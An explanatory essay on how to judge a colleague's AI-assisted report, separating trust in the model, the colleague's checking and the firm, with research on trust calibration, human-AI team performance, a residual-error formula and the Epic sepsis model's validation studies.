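# Trusting a colleague's AI-assisted work: how to tell trust in the person's checking from trust in the model

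## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Anyone who receives work done with AI has to decide how far to depend on it. Suppose an analyst at an investment firm gets a twelve-page report on a retail chain from a colleague. He drafted it with a language model, went over the draft, and sent it with a note saying he had checked it. The report gives the chain's sales growth as 7%. The analyst has to give her manager a recommendation by four o'clock. She never saw the model's draft, and she doesn't know what her colleague checked or how.

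Researchers have used the word "trust" for what a person believes about a report, what she is willing to risk on it, and what she does with it. They have studied trust in machines since the 1980s. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), the worry then was that people accepted bad advice from computerised decision aids and that operators ignored good information from control systems. AI researchers inherited this vocabulary, along with a disagreement over what the words mean.

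### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Much work on AI still uses this definition. Earlier authors had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of having already taken the risk. Lee and See organised these definitions using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour.

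Circumstances often keep people's reliance from matching their trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. The analyst could also rely on the 7% figure without trusting it, if she doubts it but has no time to look it up and puts it in her recommendation anyway. A month later, she might trust the colleague's work and think it excellent, but still recalculate his figures from the accounts instead of relying on them, because the firm requires an independent calculation.

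There is some evidence that people sometimes avoid sources they trust and rely on sources they don't. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They said they did not much trust AI but used it heavily because it was private and always available. One called it terrible at maths but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Eight volunteers' accounts of their own habits can't show how common this is, and the researchers did not observe the students' everyday use. In a review of the psychology, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report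 many cases of people who say they trust a system but don't use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

So we can't tell from the analyst's recommendation whether she trusted the report, or whether it deserved her trust. The second question is about trustworthiness, which is a property of the thing she depends on. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trustworthiness relative to a "contract", their term for a particular thing the model is supposed to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The same model might be trustworthy for summarising a company's annual report but not for working out growth rates from it, so we can't say whether it is trustworthy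 without naming the task. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk. If the analyst already knew the growth figure from the company's accounts, she would have nothing to lose by reading it in the report, and the question of trusting the report on that point would not come up.

Some philosophers would object to the phrase "trust in the model". They think people can trust only other people, because a machine can fail but cannot betray anyone. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* by asking what it would mean to feel betrayed by a car. The objection has some force here, since the analyst depends on both a colleague and a model, and only the colleague can have lied about checking. But the phrase is still usable as long as it doesn't imply that the model means well.

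### Calibration

Trust can fail to match trustworthiness. Lee and See took the word "calibration" from earlier studies of automation and used it to mean how well a person's trust in a system matches the system's capabilities. They plotted trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Below the line, people trust too little and leave good equipment unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

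Lee and See added two properties that matter for a report that mixes several kinds of work. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a bad one. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run.

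Calibration alone is not enough, because trust can match accuracy on average and still be wrong for each item. Suppose the colleague's reports contain equal numbers of summarised statements and calculated figures, and that 95% of the summaries and 65% of the calculations are right, so 80% of all items are right. If the analyst trusts every item at 80%, she is perfectly calibrated on average, but she undertrusts each summary by 15 points and overtrusts each calculation, including the 7% growth figure, by the same amount.

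Researchers still use Lee and See's basic idea in much the same form. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for calibrating trust while people use an AI system, computes a gap Δ = H − M, where H is an estimate of the person's trust and M an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. The person counts as well calibrated if Δ lies between −τ and τ, where τ is a threshold set by the designers. A gap above τ is over-trust, and one below −τ is under-trust. The analyst's 15-point gap on calculations would therefore count as over-trust with a threshold of 10 points and as good calibration with a threshold of 20. The designers recommend a lower threshold where risks are higher. Because H and M are both estimates, the analyst could learn very little from a small gap if both were poor.

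### When is trust appropriate?

Researchers agree that trust should be appropriate but disagree on what that requires. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance", "warranted trust" and several other terms in use, often with more than one definition each. One paper in their review defined appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right and didn't follow it when it was wrong. This definition is based on behaviour, so it would count the analyst as trusting a figure she used but suspected was wrong.

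Their own proposal is an equation. A person's trust is appropriate if and only if

belief about the agent's trustworthiness = the agent's actual trustworthiness.

The equation leaves out how the person formed the belief. Mehrotra and colleagues reserve "calibrated trust" for trust that a person has corrected over time and repeated use, and they say that trust can be appropriate without that process. (They also describe appropriate trust as calibrated trust maintained over many interactions, which is hard to reconcile with this claim.) Their example of appropriate trust without calibration is a shopping website whose polished design leads a visitor to trust its content without real evidence about the products. The example works only if the products are about as good as the design suggests.

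Jacovi and his co-authors set a stricter condition, that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They also use the example of an attractive interface. A well-funded developer can afford both a good model and a good interface, so the two tend to go together, and a user who judges by the interface will often be right. But the interface doesn't make the predictions accurate. If someone secretly damaged the model and left the interface alone, this user's trust wouldn't change. Their test is therefore to measure trust, change the model's actual trustworthiness, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

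The two accounts disagree when trust matches trustworthiness by luck. In an example with numbers that are again invented, a man expects every tool to be right 90% of the time, and he happens to use one that is. By the equation, his trust is appropriate because his belief equals the tool's trustworthiness. If the test replaces that tool with one that is right 60% of the time, he still expects 10 errors in a hundred outputs, but the new tool makes 40. His trust hasn't changed, so the first tool's accuracy didn't cause it, and his trust was unwarranted even when it matched that accuracy.

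Jacovi and his co-authors accept this consequence. They say a trustworthy model can receive unwarranted trust, in which case the user will not be betrayed. Trust can also be warranted but poorly calibrated, at least on the letter of their definition. If someone's trust rises and falls with a tool's accuracy but is always ten points too high, the tool's trustworthiness causes that trust, but the two never match. So neither warranted nor calibrated trust implies the other. Unfortunately, some authors treat the terms as interchangeable. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, uses "calibrated" and "warranted" for the same thing.

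The difference arguably doesn't matter in practice for a single decision. The lucky man makes the same choices and suffers the same errors as a careful colleague who studied the tool's record and arrived at 90%. But a lucky match is a weak basis for a working relationship. The analyst will get another report next month, perhaps from a different model or on a harder subject, and only the careful colleague has any reason to change his mind when the tool gets worse.

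### Distrust as a separate attitude

On Lee and See's graph, distrust is trust that falls short of what a system deserves. Several researchers think this definition is incomplete. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, point out that raising trust helps people who neglect a good system, but lowering it does not equip anyone to catch a bad output. To catch one, a person must be able to identify reasons not to rely on it, and they propose that a healthy amount of distrust alongside trust would supply this ability. Jacovi and his co-authors draw a related distinction between the absence of trust, which is a lack of belief, and distrust, which includes the belief that the other party may not act in one's interest.

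Among these works, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) has the best statistical evidence that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes. Its 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled in the questionnaire that researchers on trust in AI use most. Trust and distrust had originally been treated as opposite ends of one scale in that questionnaire, but this model fitted the new data poorly. The fit became acceptable only when the analysis allowed them to be two factors. This is suggestive, but the seven trust items are worded positively and the five distrust items negatively, so some of the split could come from how people answer negative statements.

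Paaßen and colleagues instead argue conceptually. They point out that a person can reasonably trust a system on the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them, which Lee and See's specificity already covers. Paaßen and colleagues' other example is harder to account for this way. An insurer uses a certified system to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Even if the system meets every requirement on the list, a customer has good reason for distrust, because the insurer makes money when the predictions run high. Greater accuracy would not remove that reason, which lies in how the system is used and by whom.

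Checking doesn't have to express distrust. The analyst can ask where the 7% came from without accusing her colleague of anything. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) treats users' checking of chatbots as routine. It notes that in everyday chat a person can quickly compare a claim with outside sources, which is often impossible with older decision aids at the moment of decision.

### What studies actually measure

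Even researchers who separate these concepts tend to blur them when they collect data. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but studies measure them in largely the same way. A typical experiment varies how good the AI is and counts how often people follow it, and researchers have linked that count to both ideas. A study that reports an improvement in trust calibration may therefore have shown only that people chose better when to follow the AI, even if their attitudes toward it did not change. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much empirical work instead asks people for one overall rating of trust, which cannot show calibration by itself because calibration is a relation between trust and capability.

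Benk and Sokol also object that calibration assumes someone can say whether the AI's output was correct. The company's accounts can settle this for the growth figure, but years may pass before anyone can judge the report's advice to buy the shares, and even then a good decision may have turned out badly. Benk and Sokol present no new data. They accept calibration for well-defined problems and object to its use everywhere else, which seems a fair restriction to apply to a colleague's report.

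### Working definitions

The terms have the following meanings from here on.

| Term | Meaning | In the analyst's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's willingness to depend on someone or something when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them | How willing she is to stake her recommendation on the 7% |
| Reliance | The observable act of using an output or following a recommendation, whatever the person believes about it | She puts the 7% in her recommendation |
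| Trustworthiness | How far a person, model or organisation in fact deserves dependence for a given task | How often growth figures produced this way are right |
| Trust calibration | The match between trust and trustworthiness, or the process of bringing them into line | Her 80% trust against the true 65% for calculations |
| Appropriate trust | Trust that fits the trustworthiness of whatever the person actually depends on, and rests on evidence of it | She trusts the calculations at about 65% because she has compared earlier ones with the accounts |
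| Appropriate reliance | Following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, case by case | She keeps the correct figures and replaces the wrong ones |

A reasonable person could define two of these terms differently. "Willingness" is closer to action than Lee and See's "attitude", and they warned that treating trust as an intention risks confusing its effect on behaviour with other influences, such as workload. The definition therefore works only if willingness is kept separate from the act itself. The definition of appropriate trust combines the two rival accounts, so trust that matches trustworthiness only by luck does not count. It requires trust to be based on evidence, whereas Jacovi and his co-authors require trustworthiness to cause it, because the analyst can examine a record of past reports but can hardly degrade her colleague's model to see whether her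 trust falls.

Distrust means expecting someone or something to fail or to act against one's interests, which is more than having little trust. The analyst may have little trust in this colleague because she has never worked with him, but finding an invented source in his last report would give her grounds for distrust.

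## Working out what is being trusted: the model, the colleague's checking or the organisation

The 7% in the analyst's report could be wrong in several ways. The language model may have misread the retailer's accounts, and her colleague may have missed the mistake. Or he may have noticed that the figure looked odd and sent it anyway because his manager wanted the report by noon. The number looks the same either way. When the analyst uses it, she depends on the model to get growth figures right, on her colleague to catch the ones it gets wrong, and on the firm to give him the time and standing to correct what he catches.

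She needs different evidence about the model, her colleague's checking and the firm. For the model, she needs to know how often it gets this kind of figure wrong, which someone can find out by comparing its past outputs with company accounts. Her colleague's diligence has no bearing on that. For his checking, she needs to know which figures he checked, what he compared them with, and how many of the model's errors he usually finds. High test scores for the model don't show this. For the firm, she could look at the deadlines, who may change a figure, and what happened to the last person who held up a report over a doubt. The note saying he had checked the draft is weak evidence about his checking and no evidence about the model or the firm.

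*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws a similar line for people who use an assistant themselves. It separates trust in the assistant from trust in its developers and, for each, trust in their competence from trust in their alignment, which is roughly whether their aims fit the user's. It also proposes safeguards in the assistant's design, organisations' practices and governance by third parties. The analyst never used the model, but the split between competence and alignment still helps her. A colleague who can't read a balance sheet will miss the error, as will one who never opened it, but training might help only the first.

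### Can anyone trust a model?

Philosophers who think people can trust only other people would say that the analyst merely relies on the model. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues for this view in detail. Ryan starts from three conditions that the main philosophical accounts of trust share: the person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. All three can hold when the other party is a model. But Ryan thinks real trust also requires that the other party could betray us, and that we expect it to act out of goodwill or a sense of what it owes us. Narrow AI, the only kind he considers, feels nothing about our depending on it, and nobody can hold it responsible, so it can disappoint us but not betray us.

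One could drop the last two conditions and call any confident prediction trust. Ryan answers with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan concludes that prediction without regard to motive is only reliance. (He uses "reliance" for an attitude as well as for the act, which is broader than its meaning here.)

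Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers and users avoid responsibility. He accepts that we can trust the people and organisations behind a system. For example, someone who buys on eBay relies on the site's algorithms but trusts the company to deal with fraud. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users, who are the ones accountable.

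*Trustworthy AI*, a response to several commentators, replies that if trust requires the possibility of betrayal, nearly everyone is wrong about their own attitudes. People say they trust their car because it is well maintained, and distrust the neighbour's because it is old and hasn't passed a safety test in years. A philosopher who thinks they are all mistaken should explain why the mistake is so common. Ryan has the start of an explanation, since he thinks people anthropomorphise machines. That may be right for chatbots, but it seems a strange explanation of why someone trusts a set of brakes.

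Defenders of trust in AI also have a positive account, which *Beyond the algorithm* attributes to Kelp and Simion. They take trustworthiness to be a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they hold that an artefact has something like obligations because it has functions, some from its designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. On their view, a system strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of function is as trustworthy as such a system can be, and goodwill would strengthen its trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it. The account depends on whether a function really gives the machine an obligation. Ryan could say that if a model built to calculate growth rates gets them wrong, the people who built it have failed in an obligation and the model has only malfunctioned.

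The analyst doesn't have to settle this dispute. Both sides agree that some models are more dependable than others, and she can ask how dependable this one is whichever term she uses. But Ryan is right that people remain responsible, so her colleague and the firm have to answer for the figure if it is wrong.

### How much error gets through

Suppose the colleague's report consists of many separate outputs, each either right or wrong. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of outputs he checks, d the chance that a check finds the error in a wrong output, and a the chance that he acts on an error once he finds it. He removes an error only if he checks that output, finds the error and acts on it, which happens with probability c·d·a. The share of outputs that are still wrong after his checking is therefore e(1 − c·d·a).

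He can also introduce errors. Let f be the chance that a check wrongly rejects a correct output. Correct outputs are a share 1 − e of the total, and he spoils c·f·a of them. Adding the two parts gives

residual error = e(1 − c·d·a) + (1 − e)·c·f·a.

The error rate e is a property of the model, while d and f are properties of the colleague's checking. The firm influences c and a, because heavy workloads lower c and penalties for overruling the model lower a.

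The formula assumes that a caught error is always fixed, that a rejected correct output always becomes wrong, and that the checks are independent of the model's errors, so d is the same whichever errors the model makes. It also assumes that right and wrong outputs are equally likely to be checked, so a colleague who can pick out the suspicious figures and check those will do better than the formula predicts.

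In two invented cases, a colleague checks all 1,000 figures in a model's draft and acts on every doubt (c = 1, a = 1). In the first, the model is weak and the checking is good. The model gets 100 figures wrong (e = 10%). The colleague fixes 80 of them (d = 0.8) but spoils 18 of the 900 correct ones (f = 0.02), which leaves 38 wrong figures, or 3.8%. In the second, the model is strong and the checking is poor. The model gets only 20 figures wrong (e = 2%). The colleague fixes 10 of them (d = 0.5) but spoils 49 of the 980 correct ones (f = 0.05). That leaves 59 wrong figures, or 5.9%, so the analyst would have been better off with the model's draft and its 20 errors.

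Swapping the two checkers shows how far the result depends on the pairing.

| Residual error | No checking | Good checking (d = 0.8, f = 0.02) | Poor checking (d = 0.5, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (e = 10%) | 10% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Strong model (e = 2%) | 2% | 2.4% | 5.9% |

Even the good checker does slight harm to the strong model. A check lowers the error rate only if it fixes more than it spoils, that is, if e·d > (1 − e)·f. Rearranged, the condition is

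e > f / (d + f).

This threshold is just under 2.5% for the good checker and about 9% for the poor one. Below their thresholds, both make the work worse. The threshold doesn't depend on c or a, so if the colleague checks more figures or acts on more doubts, he increases the benefit or harm of his checking but doesn't change whether it helps or harms.

Strong models are still worth checking. The colleague's checking does harm in the second case only because every correct figure he rejects is assumed to become wrong, which is often too harsh. If he doubts a correct 7% and opens the accounts, he will find 7% there and leave the figure alone, having lost five minutes. If that happened every time, even his poor checking would cut the strong model's error rate from 2% to 1%. With the other numbers unchanged, he does harm only if more than about a fifth of the correct figures he rejects end up wrong.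 This is a real danger when he replaces the model's figure with his own judgement, as he might with a sales forecast, but a small one when he can look up the answer.

Assuming that he fixes every error he catches is too generous. If he replaced a quarter of the 80 errors he caught in the first case with new errors, 58 figures would be wrong instead of 38, which is almost as bad as the second case.

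### When the colleague checks with the same model

The third assumption, independence, fails most plainly if the colleague pastes the draft back into the model that wrote it and asks whether the figures are right. If the model took the growth rate from a table of store openings because it misread the heading, it may well misread the heading again and confirm the 7%. A second run can catch chance errors, because a language model's answers vary from run to run, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

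If a share s of the errors are repeated in this way, and the second run never catches them but catches the others at the usual rate, the effective detection rate is d(1 − s). For the weak model with the good check, s = 0.5 lowers detection from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the residual error from 3.8% to 7.8%. With s = 1, the check finds no errors but still rejects 2% of the correct figures, so the residual error is 11.8%, worse than with no check. The break-even point is s ≈ 0.78. These values of s are invented too, and the true share will differ from task to task.

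The analyst also needs to know how likely a figure that passes the check is to be wrong. With an independent check that catches 80% of errors, the chance is 2.2%. If the check misses everything the model missed, the chance is 10.2%, slightly more than the model's 10% error rate before checking. In both cases, the colleague could honestly report that he had checked every figure and that this one had passed.

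Drawing on earlier studies, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports a related finding about people. When a person and an automated system have highly correlated performance, calibrating trust makes no difference to the result. The reason is again that if both get the same items wrong, nobody gains by knowing when to switch from one to the other. A human checker can therefore fail in this way too, for instance if he knows the retailer's accounts only through the model's summary of them.

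Independence matters even without a second run of the model, because it lets us measure the colleague's detection rate, d, in one place and the model's error rate, e, in another. Suppose the colleague caught 80% of errors with last year's model, and the firm buys a better one. If the new model mainly eliminates obvious errors, the remaining ones will be harder to catch, and his detection rate will fall even though he checks exactly as before. Using the new e with the old d in the formula would then overstate the quality of the delivered work.

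### What happens when people and AI work together

Something like the second case is common in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

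The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly the colleague's position.

Vaccaro and her co-authors describe one experiment that separates the model from the checker unusually well. Participants did different tasks using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, but the final, or residual, error rate was 31% for the reviews and 10%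 for the birds, a difference nobody could have predicted from the model's accuracy alone. For every hundred items, participants spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they fixed in the review task, and fixed 17 more than they spoiled in the bird task.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI, though their pooled data don't test this. Their hypothesis still gives the analyst a reason to ask whether her colleague could have written the report well without the model, which she might not otherwise think to ask.

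The average may not apply directly to her case, because the results varied enormously between experiments and about 85% of them concerned choices from a fixed set of options. Writing a report is closer to what the researchers call a creation task. On those tasks, people working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations, though this could be chance, since there were only 34 results. The difference between creation tasks and choice tasks was statistically significant. The experiments also predate today's models. If models now outperform people on more tasks than in 2023, more everyday work falls in the range where these experiments found losses, but people may also have learned when to leave a good draft alone.

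Many firms would never send out unchecked AI work, for legal or ethical reasons. For them, the relevant comparison is arguably with people working alone rather than with the AI alone, and that comparison favours the combination. When the AI was better at the task than people were, people with its help outperformed people without it by 0.74 standard deviations. So the colleague can be right that the model has improved his reports, and the analyst is still right to wonder whether the colleague's edits improved the model's draft.

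### Whom people credit and blame

All this assumes that the analyst can separate the evidence about the model from the evidence about her colleague, which people may not do on their own. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* with 157 people recruited online, who played students planning a course schedule with a human advisor. In half of the conditions, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor at first failed to notice. Then either the advisor found the mistake in a rule book, the advisor asked an AI assistant, which found it, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule but could not verify it.

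The mistakes considerably reduced participants' trust in the advisor. When the advisor worked without AI, participants rated the advisor's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 on average if nothing went wrong and at 64 if the advisor had missed the invalid course. When the advisor used the AI, the averages were 83 and 67. Participants were also less willing to use the advisor again after a mistake. But their trust in the AI assistant was about the same whether or not they had seen it catch a mistake. Ratings of the advisor and AI as a team fell less, and less consistently, than the advisor's own.

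The design doesn't show that participants were unfair to the AI, because they had little basis for judging it. The AI was never wrong. It corrected the mistake in the conditions that contained one and had nothing to correct in the others. Participants therefore saw it succeed once at most, with no sign of how it had reached its answer, which reveals little about its error rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why trust in the AI did not change. To know how people divide trust when both parties are fallible, we would need an AI that sometimes raises false alarms or misses mistakes.

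Their results also weakly suggest that a mistake puts people off a human advisor less when AI is involved. On a seven-point scale, willingness to use the advisor again was 2.0 points lower after a mistake without AI, 1.2 points lower when the advisor called on the AI, and 0.6 points lower when the AI monitored automatically. The differences between these drops were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

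In this experiment the AI checked the human, whereas the analyst's colleague checks the AI, so the result doesn't transfer directly. The condition without AI may be closer to her case than it looks, because the advisor found and corrected the mistake without help and still scored about 20 points lower than an advisor with nothing to correct. If the same holds for reports, a colleague who writes "I found two wrong figures and fixed them" may be trusted less than one who writes "all checked", even though only the first has given some evidence that his checks find errors.

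### Trust borrowed from colleagues

People can also trust a model because of the people around it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees at a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. For half of the decisions, employees got recommendations from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with promotions and holidays, and whose workings the employees could not follow. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the simple algorithm, and their decisions turned out better.

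From 31 interviews with 14 employees, the researchers identified two reasons why staff accepted this opaque model more readily than the simple one. The first is what they call overconfident troubleshooting. Employees thought they understood the simple algorithm, made up stories about why it had gone wrong, and overruled it, which led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. The second is that employees knew their peers had helped to develop and test the opaque model. According to Brown's MIT Sloan article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and employees' inability to question the model. In their abstract, they say only that involving peers "may" make acceptance more likely. The experiment compared two algorithms that differed in several ways, and the evidence on peers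 comes from the interviews, so the study can't isolate how much the peers' testing contributed.

Whatever its share, this trust passes from one level to another, and that can be reasonable. If experienced allocators tested the model and kept it because it did well, their approval is evidence about e, but not about what happens to a particular recommendation after the model produces it. If a respected partner at her firm had approved the language model after a careful trial, the analyst would have reason to expect fewer errors in the draft, but the approval wouldn't show whether her colleague had checked the 7%.

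### When trust spreads too far

Trust and distrust also spread between parts of a system that have little to do with each other. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised four drones that made automated recommendations. In one condition all four drones were perfectly reliable, and in another, one was faulty. Participants who got feedback about the drones had better-calibrated trust overall, but they still trusted the three sound drones less, and verified their recommendations more often, when the fourth was faulty. de Visser and colleagues call this a system-wide trust strategy. The extra checking was wasted effort, since the sound drones were just as reliable in both conditions.

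Kim and colleagues also cite Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), who showed that trust can spread between the stages of a workflow when people can evaluate only some of them. The analyst is in this position if she can judge the report's description of the retailer's strategy but not its calculations. After reading two pages that she knows to be accurate, she is more inclined to trust the 7% figure.

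Whether she should extend her trust or distrust from one part of the work to another depends on what the two parts have in common. If she finds an invented source on page three, she knows her colleague's check failed there, and she has reason to worry about page nine because he checked that too. An accurate description of strategy is much weaker evidence about the calculations. The model may be good at describing strategy and bad at calculating, and the colleague may not have needed to correct anything in the description, in which case she can't learn from it whether he is able to find errors.

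Other people's opinions complicate this further. The National Academies committee believes that trust in a system depends partly on reputation and even gossip, and it complains that researchers have neglected the organisational and social side of trust. In *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) suggest that a nurse's distrust of an AI system could make a doctor distrust it too. In their proposed theory, each team member has a separate level of trust in every other member, each pair and the whole team.

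Ulfert and colleagues' theory has very little data behind it so far. They searched for studies of mutual or team trust in teams of humans and AI and found 186 articles, of which four met their criteria. Two were theoretical papers. The other two were experiments that measured one human's trust in another team member or in the team, and neither covered all the relationships in the theory.

Still, the analyst has good reason to consider whether to trust the colleague and the model as a pair. The same good checker cut the weak model's errors by more than half but slightly increased the strong model's, so she could know that her colleague is careful and the model is accurate and still misjudge what they produce together. The simplest remedy is to record how often the figures he delivers turn out to be wrong, which measures the residual error without estimating e, d or f. The record would cover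 only this colleague using this model under this firm's deadlines, so she would have to start another if he switched models.

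## Judging whether the model deserves reliance on this kind of case

The formula for residual error uses a single error rate, e, for everything the model produces. But the analyst is relying on one growth figure from one retailer's accounts, and the model may be much better or worse at such figures than at the rest of the report. An overall accuracy rate also usually comes from data the developer chose, and it may describe a version of the model her colleague no longer uses.

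### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had all of these problems with a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Doctors need to treat sepsis early but often can't tell whether a patient has it. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

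A University of Michigan team measured how well the scores from Epic's model separate patients with sepsis from the rest. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan team found 0.63. In outside tests of the same model, the AUC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

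The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised alerts in 6,971 stays, most of them false alarms. If an alert counts as a prediction of sepsis, these figures imply that the model was right in about 80% of stays. A model that never raised an alert would have been right in about 93%, because only 7% of stays involved sepsis. Neither percentage helps a doctor with a particular patient. The patient's chance of sepsis is about 7% before the doctor looks at the model, 12% if there is an alert and 5% if there isn't, so the doctor learns little either way.

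Part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came from what each counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. This seems right, since a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics gains nothing from a correct warning.

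Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Some of its accuracy could be circular, because its alerts were live and may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. They found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

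The new version still behaves very differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory in Atlanta would need to set its alert at a score of 37 out of 100, and Michigan at 14. A nurse who learned at Emory which scores are worrying would overlook many septic patients in Michigan.

Updates create a similar problem. If her hospital has switched to the new version, a doctor who sensibly learned to ignore the first one would now be ignoring a better tool. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. If a vendor changes the model behind a product but keeps the name, the analyst's colleague could be in the same position as the doctor without knowing it.

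Accuracy also varies between patients in the same hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently in one Massachusetts hospital system. Its AUC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and the model can easily rank them below someone who is seriously ill. For predictions for the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

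The analyst therefore wants a record of how this version of the model has performed on cases like hers, but she will find fewer cases the more closely she tries to match her own. Figures from small clothing chains with unusual accounting years may be the most similar, but if her colleague has produced only four of them, she can't learn much from their error rate.

### When is a check worth its cost?

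Let p be the chance that this particular output is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through, and k the cost of checking. With d again the chance that a check finds the error, a check is worth making if

p · d · L > k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong growth figure would cost the firm £2,000, and that looking it up takes £30 of someone's time and finds 80% of errors. If the figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £80, so the analyst should make it. If the chance is 1%, the check is worth £16 and she should not. The check breaks even when the chance of error is 30 / (0.8 × 2,000), or just under 1.9%.

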